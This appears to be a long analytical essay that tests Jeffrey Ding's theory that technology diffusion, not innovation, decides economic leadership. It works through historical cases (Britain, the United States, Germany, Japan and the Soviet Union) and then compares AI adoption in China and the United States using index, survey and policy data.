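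On skills, Ding argues that American colleges adapted faster. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862, when Congress began to give states land to fund colleges of agriculture and "the mechanic arts", and 126 by 1917. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he says that these colleges built up mechanical engineering all over the country, not only at elite universities, and that American engineers had closer ties to entrepreneurs. Britain, in his account for Stanford HAI, trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but Ding considers their education too theoretical. Some Germans agreed, including the Berlin professor Alois Riedler, who praised American teaching laboratories after visiting the 1893 Chicago exhibition and campaigned for German colleges to build their own.

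Shared standards helped too. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia toolmaker, proposed a standard screw thread with flat edges to replace the rounded British one. The rounded thread took more skill and more tools to cut. An ordinary mechanic could cut the flat thread with simple equipment, so more shops could adopt it.

### Other explanations of the American overtaking

Historians have questioned almost every part of this account, and some of their objections do more damage than others.

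American and German factories differed less than it sounds. Richter argues in *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* that toolmakers in the two countries exchanged so much technology and knowledge between 1870 and 1930 that it is misleading to describe two separate paths. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2016) found that metalworking in the two countries from 1929 to 1944 used similar types of machines in different proportions. By 1945 Germany had caught up with the United States in the amount of capital and the specific technologies it used.

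Ding can accept most of this. If Germans could get the same machines, access to the technology cannot explain why Americans used more of them, which is roughly what he claims. The metalworking evidence also comes from a later period, but it suggests that a lag in adoption can disappear within a couple of decades when a government invests heavily in one sector, as the Nazi state did when it rearmed.

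American strength in making machines fits Ding's theory less well. In 1913 the United States produced half of the world's machinery and Germany about a fifth. A leading-sector theorist could say that Ding has merely found the right leading sector. Ding would answer that the machine tool industry was small and that the value of its tools came from their use in other industries. But a country that made half of the world's machinery is a poor example of a follower beating the innovators through adoption alone.

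Bakker and colleagues also tested and rejected a claim that resembles Ding's, that American growth in this era was a "yeast process" in which one dominant technology, such as electricity, makes the whole economy grow together. They found many separate sources of innovation instead. Ding isn't committed to electricity in this period, so the finding does not refute him. But growth would be broad whether a single technology had spread everywhere or dozens of unrelated technologies had each improved their own industry. The 29 per cent figure is therefore evidence against leading-sector theory but only weak evidence for diffusion theory.

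The most serious challenge to the theory comes from Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998), which compares productivity by sector. American output per worker rose from about 90 per cent of the British level around 1870 to nearly 120 per cent around 1910. In manufacturing, though, American workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and the ratio changed little. The United States overtook Britain overall because Americans left farming for more productive work and because American services improved relative to British ones. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from about half in 1870 to about a third in 1910.

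This is a problem for an explanation based on machine tools, which were mainly used in manufacturing. If the factories had a large lead before 1870 and roughly the same lead in 1910, they cannot directly account for the change in between. Machine tools may still have mattered indirectly. They made the reapers that allowed fewer people to farm more land, and the typewriters and railway equipment that service firms used. Growth in manufacturing also provided jobs for people who left the land. Broadberry's work on services, like Ding's account, is about putting technology to use, in this case in large, standardised operations such as railways and telegraph companies. But the technologies are different, and clerks and managers are at least as important as mechanical engineers.

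Resources may explain part of the rest. Gavin Wright (1990) found in *The Origins of American Industrial Success* that America's manufactured exports relied heavily on minerals and other non-renewable resources, and that this reliance grew between 1880 and 1920. By 1913 the United States was the leading producer of coal, iron ore, copper, petroleum and several other minerals. It also had about twice as many people as Britain, in a single market without internal tariffs. A factory that can sell 100,000 identical sewing machines has a much better reason to buy specialised tools than one that can sell 10,000.

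Resources and market size could also explain why adoption was wide in America, so they compete with Ding's explanation, engineering education. They do not contradict the claim that wide adoption made America rich. The United States had more engineers, more minerals and more customers all at once, so its history alone cannot show how much the engineers contributed to wide adoption.

### Why electrification took forty years

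Ding does not rely on electricity to explain the overtaking because it spread through American factories too late. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the classic account. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920 and reached about four fifths by 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole system had to run even if only one machine was in use. Many owners who tried electricity began with group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines. This saved some power but left the building as it was. Once every machine had its own motor, the heavy shafts were no longer needed. Factories could then have lighter roofs and a single storey, and a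 breakdown in one department no longer stopped the others.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait before switching to electricity. Their steam engines still worked, and scrapping a sound building to save on power rarely paid. Electricity from utilities was expensive until steam turbines and larger power stations lowered its price. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, mostly by trial and error. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

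By that time the United States had been ahead of Britain for two decades, so electricity may have extended the American lead but could not have created it.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared factory electrification in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no productivity boost common to all five countries. The American experience of the 1920s, which economists often treat as the model for later technologies, may have been unusual.

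Alexander Field goes further in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), arguing that the concept of general-purpose technologies (GPTs) has caused more confusion than insight and that historians should do without it. Nearly everyone's list includes steam, electricity and computing, but scholars disagree about what else belongs there, and the criteria do not settle the matter. The difficulty is practical, as Ding's choices show. In the first two periods he gives the main role to iron machinery and interchangeable manufacture, rather than steam and electricity, which have the strongest claim to the label. He has good reasons for both choices, based on timing. But if timing helps to decide which technology counts, a match between the technology and the timing is weaker evidence for the theory.

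### Japan, 1960 to 2000

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Henry Kissinger warned in the *Washington Post* that its economic strength would eventually become military strength, and a poll late in the decade found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. The fear had a basis in fact, since Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips. Ding told ChinaTalk that Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level.

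Japan then stopped catching up. Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, estimated that total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1983 and 1991, but by only 0.2 per cent a year between 1991 and 2000. Productivity therefore rose by about 2 per cent over those last nine years, when the earlier rate would have raised it by about 24 per cent.

In the United States, productivity growth picked up after 1995, and industries that used computers heavily, such as retail, wholesale trade and finance, accounted for much of the improvement. A retail chain could record each sale at the till, send the data to its warehouses and reorder stock automatically. Japan made many of the components for such systems, but its service firms were slower to organize their work around them.

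Ding blames a shortage of software engineers in Japan. In the ChinaTalk interview he says that Japan set up centres of excellence at certain universities but did not increase the number of institutions that could train programmers. Its university system was centralised and slow to change its courses, while American universities had more freedom to build up computer science. The United States also recruited students and engineers from abroad, but Japan took in few.

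*Going Soft* (Arora, Branstetter and Drev, 2013), a study of patents and company performance, reached a related conclusion. As innovation in information technology came to depend more on software, Japanese firms fell behind American ones, most of all in the products that used the most software. This supports Ding on the importance of software skills, but it describes a failure to innovate as well as a failure to adopt. By the 1990s Microsoft and Intel controlled the main standards of the personal computer, so a leading-sector theorist could reply that the United States had won back the sector that mattered. Ding discusses this argument under the name "Wintelism", from Windows and Intel. It weakens the contrast between Japanese invention and American adoption, because the United States both invented and adopted software.

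The American gains were also uneven. The McKinsey Global Institute reported in 2001 that just six industries accounted for almost all of the acceleration in productivity after 1995. Two made computers or chips, and the others, including retail and wholesale trade, were mostly users of the technology. The gains were therefore broader than one leading sector but much narrower than the whole economy.

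### Was Japan ever a real challenger?

David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, makes a simpler objection in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, which is that Japan was too small. He gives its population in the 1990s as 130 million and that of the United States as 350 million, and concludes that Japan would have needed about three times the American income per person to match the American economy. The United States actually had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan would have needed about twice the American income per person, but nobody expected that either.

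Kang also thinks that Japan's stagnation had little to do with computers. Its economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, which he attributes to a political system that avoided reform and a society that was comfortable and turned inwards. As a sign of this inward turn, he notes that the number of Japanese studying in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023.

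Ding replies that he is trying to explain differences in productivity among great powers, not in population. Japan ranked among the top six countries on a measure that combines the size of an economy with its efficiency. In the first half of the 1990s, its income per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output at 71 per cent. He therefore considers Japan's challenge "very real".

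This is a good reply on productivity. A smaller country can become more efficient than a larger one, and under leading-sector theory Japan had a fair chance of doing so. The figure of 71 per cent is less convincing, because a country with half the American population and 85 per cent of American income per person would have a little over 40 per cent of American output. The higher figure probably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was exceptionally strong. Ding defines a great power by both efficiency and size, and Japan, though a serious rival in efficiency, was never close to the United States in size.

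His reply does not address Kang's other point, about the causes of stagnation. Kang's evidence includes a fall in student numbers after 2000, which came too late to explain a slowdown that began around 1991. But other causes are more plausible. Japanese share and land prices collapsed at the start of the decade, and banks kept lending to firms that could not repay, which tied up workers and capital in failing businesses. Hayashi and Prescott themselves suspected that policies which propped up inefficient firms had reduced productivity growth, and they also pointed to a shorter working week. Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy were among the reasons for the stall. It is still unclear how much of it was due to slow computerisation.

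### The cross-country test

Ding's book also uses a statistical test to examine the link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers across a broad range of countries, not just great powers. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen see this as a check on whether a pattern found in a few historical cases holds more generally.

The test covers only the link between skills and adoption. It does not examine power transitions, or whether countries that computerised more became more productive than their rivals. The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because a country that already uses many computers has more reason to train software engineers. Statistical controls can reduce that problem but seldom remove it. The test is still useful, because the historical cases offer more competing explanations for the link between skills and adoption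 than for any other part of the theory.

### How much can three cases prove?

Three cases can refute a strong claim more easily than they can establish one. If dominance of the most advanced industries were enough for economic leadership, Germany would have become the most productive economy by 1914 and Japan by 2000, but neither did. Most of the objections above do not affect this conclusion. Whether Japan stalled because it lacked programmers or because it had bad banks, its lead in electronics was not enough to make it the most productive economy.

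It is harder to support the positive claim that wide adoption made the winners rich and that engineering education made adoption wide. Britain, the United States and Japan differed from their rivals in dozens of ways, and three cases are too few to separate that many causes. The United States is also the winner in two of the three. Whatever made it good at spreading machine tools, whether its colleges, its large market or its openness to immigrants, was probably still there when computers arrived, so its second success is not an entirely independent test.

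All three cases also involve technologies that rivals could obtain. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but British mechanics went abroad anyway. One of them, William Cockerill, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. German firms could buy American machine tools, and Japanese firms could buy American computers. The history is therefore a good guide to competition over technologies that reach rivals within a few years, but a much poorer guide to competition over a technology that its inventor could keep to itself.

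## Was China overrated in the way the Soviet Union was?

One of Drezner's complaints about diffusion theory was that it works only in hindsight. Ding's research applies the theory to China, a country that is still rising. He argues that American officials have overestimated China as a technological power, much as an earlier generation overestimated the Soviet Union after it launched the first satellite in 1957.

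### Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity

A country's innovation capacity is its ability to produce technologies new to the world, and its diffusion capacity is its ability to adopt new technologies widely, wherever they come from. A country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity. In his 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding argued that such a country is less likely to keep rising than its patents and laboratories suggest.

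Analysts have plenty of data on innovation, such as spending on research and development, patents, scientific papers and the rankings of the best universities. They also need statistics to measure diffusion, such as the share of firms that use cloud computing or how often universities work with businesses. Ding told Johanna Costigan in a ChinaFile interview that these are a lot harder to get. That may be one reason the Commission's 2022 report contained the word "innovation" 146 times and the word "diffusion" twice.

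In most countries the two abilities go together. Where they differ, Ding expects diffusion to be the better guide to long-run growth. He cites two studies, one of which attributes 93 per cent of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity to knowledge from abroad. That average probably overstates how much the United States relies on foreign knowledge, because the country does so much of the world's research itself.

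The other study, by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, found that new books on technology tracked later productivity more closely than R&D spending and patents did. This is better evidence about when productivity will rise than about which country will lead. Firms often apply for patents years before they have anything to sell, while publishers bring out manuals when a product is about to reach its users.

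Ding limits his claim to economic growth. He told the Commission that innovation may deserve priority in judging a country's prestige, its control over supply chains or its military power.

### Why the Soviet Union invented more than it used

After Sputnik, Western scholars and officials came to see the Soviet Union as a "rising technological juggernaut", a phrase Ding quotes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*. The usual indicators supported this view. In 1970 the Soviet Union spent 3.28 per cent of its output on R&D, against 2.57 per cent in the United States. American policymakers also worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States.

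Ordinary Soviet factories lagged behind the country's pioneering innovations. One comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1969 that no major Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as that of its counterparts in the United States or Western Europe. So some American analysts recognized the weakness before the productivity slowdown of the 1970s made it obvious.

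Steel is a good example. In the older method, workers poured molten steel into moulds, let it cool into ingots and reheated the ingots to roll them into shape. In continuous casting, the steel passes through a water-cooled mould and comes out as one long strand, which saves fuel and wastes less metal. Soviet engineers helped pioneer the method, but in 1980 the Soviet Union cast only 10.7 per cent of its steel this way, while Japan cast 59 per cent.

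Soviet managers had good reasons not to adopt new technology. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a steelworks has a target of a million tonnes a year, and its managers earn a large bonus only if they reach it. Installing new equipment stops part of the works and cuts that year's output to 950,000 tonnes, so the managers lose the bonus. The next year the works can produce 1,050,000 tonnes, but the planners raise the target to match, so the managers have lost a year's bonus and gained nothing. Managers had even less reason to adopt continuous casting where the plan measured output in tonnes of molten steel, because much of its benefit was that less steel was wasted afterwards.

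A capitalist steelworks that delayed would have lost customers to its rivals. Joseph Berliner, an economist who studied Soviet managers, thought this threat was a large part of what the Soviet economy lacked. He called the threat the "invisible foot" of competition, a counterpart to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

The organisation of research made adoption harder still. Most Soviet R&D took place in institutes under the ministries or the Academy of Sciences, and factories had few laboratories of their own. An institute could meet its plan by finishing a prototype, even if no factory used it. Factory engineers who found faults in the prototype had little influence over its designers.

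None of this prevented the Soviet Union from succeeding in space. The leadership could give a rocket programme the best engineers and first call on scarce materials, and the military, as the customer, could reject poor work. The programme also needed only a few working rockets. To modernise steel, the state had to change practices at a great many plants, each with its own managers and target. Priority projects may have slowed that work by taking skilled people and good materials away from ordinary industry. The rocket programme is therefore a poor guide to what a megaproject would do for a whole economy.

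How much slow adoption contributed to the Soviet decline is less certain. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education, which fits Ding's account. But it attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns to capital, with total factor productivity growing at a steady rate. On these estimates, poor adoption could explain why the Soviet Union got so little from its investment, but it less easily explains why growth kept falling. The two explanations overlap, since an economy that keeps installing the same old machines will run into diminishing returns sooner.

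### How Ding measured China's deficit

To look for a similar gap in China, Ding used the Global Innovation Index, which combines about 80 indicators and is published every year by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. He sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. The first included the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms, and the second included the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

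| Average rank in the 2020 index | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Gap between the two | 33.4 | 15.0 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. From this and the evidence below, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) concludes that China is "far from being a science and technology superpower".

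Ding's evidence on digital technology is older than the index. A 2017 report by the International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, ranked China 83rd for access to and use of information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also cites Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020 to show that businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software, smart sensors, robots and digital factories.

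He accepts that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly but regards them as exceptions. This is a fair answer to Allison and Schmidt, who treated the popularity of WeChat Pay as a sign of strength in AI. Shops may take payment by phone while the factories that supply them still keep their records on paper.

In his testimony, Ding also disputes their comparison of the two countries' graduate totals, which did not adjust for what the graduates had learned. He proposed a minimum standard for AI teaching, which a university met if any of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones met it.

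This standard is an odd choice for Ding's theory. He credits America's rise to colleges that trained ordinary engineers, and in the same testimony he recommends more support for community colleges, few of which would pass his test. A college can teach people to install and adapt AI models without publishing any research on them, so the test measures innovation more than diffusion. It also gives a university with 500 AI students the same weight as one with 20. The data come from CSRankings, a website that relies on volunteers to list each department's staff and so may miss some Chinese universities.

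Ding also cites *Computer Science Skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka et al., 2019), which gave final-year computer science students in the four countries the same exam. The Americans scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the Chinese. If scores follow a bell curve, the average American student would have outscored nearly four fifths of the Chinese students. Students at China's elite universities did about as well as the average American. Diffusion theory would give reason to worry about this pattern of excellent training at the top and much weaker training elsewhere.

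Ding traces some of this to how the government spends its money. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its output on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on R&D. To improve AI teaching, the education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI that year. In a survey of people in computer vision published in February 2021, 7 per cent of respondents had taken it. Ding thought it was too early to judge the results.

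Ding's evidence about universities and industry most resembles the Soviet case. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both a university and a company as Chinese researchers did. In 2019 China's state news agency listed the lack of technical exchange between universities and companies among five weaknesses of the country's AI workforce. Ding told Costigan that government institutes still do much of China's research and that American law makes it easier to turn university research into a start-up. He described these weaknesses in China's system as remnants of central planning. An essay in China Leadership Monitor also cites regulatory obstacles and concludes that China has an "AI implementation gap".

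Ding thinks overestimating China is dangerous as well as inaccurate. In the interview, he compares it to the Cold War "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles that caused the United States to waste money and helped drive an arms race.

### Newer editions of the index

China has since risen in the overall ranking, from 14th in 2020 to 11th in 2024 and tenth in 2025, its first year in the top ten, according to WIPO (2025). The United States ranked third in 2025 and third of 139 economies in 2026, according to WIPO's *Which are the Most Innovative Economies in 2026?* (2026). China has 25 of the top 100 innovation clusters in 2026, five more than the United States, according to IPWatchdog's *China Outshines U.S. With More Top Innovation Clusters in WIPO Global Innovation* (2026).

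None of this answers Ding, because WIPO identifies those clusters mainly from research and invention, and the overall ranking mixes the two capacities. But some of the individual indicators in WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) contradict his description. China ranks eighth for R&D collaboration between universities and industry, based on a survey, and fourth for the share of papers that public researchers write with industry. These figures cover all fields, so Chinese AI could still have been an exception, but they make it hard to argue that Chinese universities in general were cut off from business as Soviet institutes were.

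Other indicators fit the pattern Ding found. China ranks second for the R&D spending of its top three firms and fifth for its top three universities, but only 33rd for ICT use and 66th for ICT access. It spends 3.3 per cent of its output on education, which ranks 95th.

China's average rank in the 2024 figures also depends heavily on how the indicators are sorted. The table below gives its average rank for three illustrative lists of indicators, which are not the ones Ding used.

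| List | Indicators, with China's rank in 2024 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | R&D spending 14, top firms' R&D 2, top universities 5, patents 2, international patent applications 14, scientific articles 32, citations 8 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion, short list | ICT access 66, ICT use 33, software spending 28, university-industry collaboration 8, state of business clusters 1 | 27.2 |
| Diffusion, long list | The same five, plus joint ventures and alliances 75, foreign direct investment 84, imports of ICT services 72 | 45.9 |

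A researcher could defend either diffusion list. There is good reason to include joint ventures, foreign investment and imported services, because foreign technology can enter a country through all three. But they are weak evidence of whether a brewery in Hunan uses the technology once it has arrived. Adding them moves China's average by almost 19 places, nearly as much as the 20-place gap between China and the United States in Ding's calculation. China does worse on diffusion than on innovation with either list, but the size of that deficit is partly a matter of judgement.

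WIPO revises its indicators and methods between editions and warns that this affects comparisons over time, so the difference between these averages and Ding's can't be treated as a change since 2020.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Averaging ranks ignores how far apart countries' scores are. In the 2024 index, China scores 89.6 out of 100 for ICT access and 84.6 for ICT use, yet it ranks 66th for access and 33rd for use because so many countries score near the top for access. Its rank of 66th could therefore reflect a gap of a few points rather than a serious weakness.

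A country's size also distorts the comparison. WIPO divides most of its indicators by population or output, which suits a theory about productivity. But it doesn't adjust the indicators for the top three firms and top three universities, and Ding puts both in the innovation group. A country with 1.4 billion people and a huge economy will almost always have three very good universities and three very large firms, even if the rest are mediocre. If the diffusion indicators are mostly national averages, large countries will tend to show a deficit whatever their institutions are like. The American gap of 15 places is weak evidence of this. China's gap of 33 places is about 18 places wider than the American one.

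Income matters as well. China's output per person was about $23,300 in the 2024 profile, adjusted for prices, and WIPO classes the country as upper-middle-income. Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries use most technologies less intensively. An average rank of 47th is fairly good for a country at China's income level, and the deficit is large mainly because China is unusually strong in innovation. The Soviet Union's problem was the low level of technology in use, which its stronger innovation concealed.

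Proportional measures can also understate a large country's power. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output with a quarter of American output per person. ITIF's *Wake Up, America* (2023), a think-tank report which argues that China is overtaking the United States in innovation capacity, therefore calculates both a proportional index and one based on gross output. Ding defines a great power by both size and efficiency, but his split of the index covers only efficiency.

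The index is least informative about workforce skills, the factor that matters most in diffusion theory. The 2024 profile has no figures for China on the share of students who graduate in science and engineering, the share of firms that offer formal training, or employment in knowledge-intensive jobs. It does rank China first for school test results, but those date from 2018 and cover only Beijing, Shanghai and two prosperous provinces. Research that Ding cites found that too few young people elsewhere in China were completing upper secondary school.

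Some of the evidence on digitisation was out of date when he used it. In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he gives China's ICT rank as 83rd, in the present tense, although that figure comes from the 2017 report. He also writes that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots. WIPO's 2024 profile puts the growth in China's robots at 31.5 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022, enough to multiply their number by about 15. Adoption was not slow in that decade, although China started from a low base and robots are concentrated in a few industries, such as cars and electronics.

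### Where the Soviet comparison fails

The biggest difference is competition. A Chinese manufacturer that ignores a cheaper method can lose its customers to a firm in the next city, a danger the manager of a Soviet steelworks did not face. Chinese businesses also pay for most of the country's research, 78 per cent according to the 2024 profile. WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) ranks China second on this indicator and cites this as a sign of the private sector's growing role.

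That reading is a little generous, since the figure includes state-owned businesses. China's four largest corporate spenders on R&D in the 2024 profile are Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and China State Construction Engineering, the last of which is state-owned. But even China's state-owned firms usually face some competition, and they employ engineers who can adapt new technology for their own use. The Soviet Union left most of that work to separate institutes.

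China also trades far more freely than the Soviet Union did. High-tech exports make up 26.3 per cent of its trade, the highest share in the world, and high-tech imports make up 19.9 per cent, the eighth highest. Firms that export have to match foreign competitors, and firms that import machinery get the technology in it without having to invent it. The Soviet Union traded mainly with its allies, and Western governments restricted what it could buy. However, American controls now limit China's access to advanced chips, and its rank of 84th for foreign investment is one of its weakest.

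Even China's R&D spending is less like the Soviet Union's than it seems. China spent 2.68 per cent of its output on R&D in 2024, according to an official quoted in WIPO's *China Cracks GII Top 10*. The Soviet share in 1970 was much higher. Businesses pay for most of China's R&D, so more of the money probably goes on products intended for sale than it did in the Soviet Union.

The two economies resemble each other more closely in how they grew. Investment accounts for 43.1 per cent of China's output, the second-highest share in the world. Output per worker rose by 6.6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2023, but it can rise just because workers have more equipment. *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (Brandt and colleagues, 2020), a World Bank paper that Ding cites, found that growth in total factor productivity fell from nearly 3 per cent a year in the decade before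 the 2008 financial crisis to under 1 per cent in the decade after it. Slow adoption of technology could have caused this, but so could the lending boom after 2008, when banks and local governments put enormous sums into property and infrastructure, some of it with very low returns.

American assessments around 2020 often overrated China by treating patents, graduates and phone payments as proof that its whole economy was advanced. But comparing China to the Soviet Union overcorrects for that error. Soviet managers avoided new technology because the plan penalised them for adopting it, and the state could not have changed this without giving up much of the planning system. China's weaknesses were mostly ones that other middle-income countries have overcome, such as uneven universities, low spending on education and firms that had not yet bought much software. Such weaknesses can shrink within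 a decade or two if the government spends more on training and competition pushes firms to adopt new technology, so evidence from 2017 to 2021 is a weak basis for predicting how widely China will use AI.

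## Is China or the United States spreading AI through its economy faster?

Most of the evidence for China's diffusion deficit dates from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when few firms anywhere used generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Hundreds of millions of people now use it in China alone. Under diffusion theory, the relevant measures are how many industries use AI, how much of their work they do with it, whether small firms have it, and how many people can adapt it to a particular job. Both countries are at an early stage by these measures. Chinese consumers took up AI faster than American ones in 2025, but the figures for firms are based on such different measures that we can't tell from them which country is ahead.

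### China's "AI Plus" policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), told ministries and provincial governments to carry out "AI Plus", a national policy for spreading AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The industrial part covers farming, law, finance and logistics as well as factories.

In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke points out that the policy document never mentions artificial general intelligence. He takes this as a sign that Beijing puts adoption first. He also says, wrongly, that the document never mentions chips. In it, the State Council promises support for AI chips and very large computing clusters.

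The policy's two numerical targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. (AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The State Council does not define the rate. It could mean the share of households that own such a device, the share of new phones with AI built in, or the share of firms that use an agent. The State Council's list of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, so China might reach 70 per cent largely because people replaced their old phones.

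*'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), a state newspaper article, described a more demanding target: more than 70 per cent adoption of AI applications in the six priority areas. That would be much closer to what diffusion theory is about, but the official text does not support this reading.

Many of the other measures resemble Ding's recommendations. The State Council wants common technical standards, test sites where industries can try out AI, and companies that sell ready-made AI services to businesses without their own engineers. It also wants rules that tolerate failed experiments. It calls for AI education at every level and training for workers, but also for "unconventional approaches" to producing leading experts. China was already good at training an elite but weak in ordinary colleges. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, finds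 the sections on data, computing power and talent "pretty vague" and says they largely repeat existing policies.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and each region adapts it to local conditions. Harvard's D3, a research institute on digital business, describes a "cascading" process in which local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. The city government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker, to bring the company into the local car supply chain.

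Ministries also write plans for their own sectors. The plan for manufacturing, published in January 2026, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and a group of service providers that "understand AI and know industry", according to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The service providers may matter more than the benchmark firms, because a small parts maker can learn only a limited amount from watching a large, well-funded factory.

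### How much American firms use AI

The best evidence on American firms comes from a Census Bureau survey. The Bureau splits 1.2 million employers into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business is asked once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent respond, a low rate that still yields about 20,000 answers from each panel.

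Until November 2025 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to ask whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes to the wider question rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent at the beginning of October. These percentages come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by Kent Applied, a consultant.

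On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new term does not seem to have confused many people, but a careful comparison should use only results up to the beginning of October.

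AI use is spread unevenly across the American economy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance used AI in early May, but only about 14 per cent in retail did. Health care was a little above the national average. Manufacturing was well below the average at the end of 2025, when about 12 per cent of manufacturers used AI.

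Small firms use AI less than large ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in every size group below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen. The Census Bureau had found no significant growth between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, so much of the growth in this group seems to be recent.

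Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms that had adopted AI used it in only one to three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 per cent of adopters, and production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Workers also use AI lightly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that about 41 per cent of the workforce had used generative AI for work by November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week.

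Other surveys produce much higher figures. One survey of executives implies that 78 per cent of the American labour force works at firms that use AI. This figure is higher partly because the survey weights firms by their number of employees. Suppose a town has one firm with 910 employees and nine firms with 10 each, and only the big firm uses AI. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of employees work at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census data by employment raises the rate from 18 to 32 per cent. The rest of the difference comes from who was asked and how the question was worded. Allen also suspects that senior managers now feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

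The highest figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's own training programme for small business owners. In August 2026, 86 per cent of their businesses used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Even in this unusually ambitious group, only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

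### Chinese users and factories

China's official figures on consumer use of AI come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet users. ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that 515 million people were using generative AI in June 2025, up 266 million in six months. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives a figure of 602 million for December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the number had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by June 2026.

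The number of users therefore grew fastest in the first half of 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and before the State Council announced AI Plus. China added roughly 90 to 100 million users in each of the next two half-years. The latest figure is also an estimate, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang 2026), the Chinese version of the Xinhua story.

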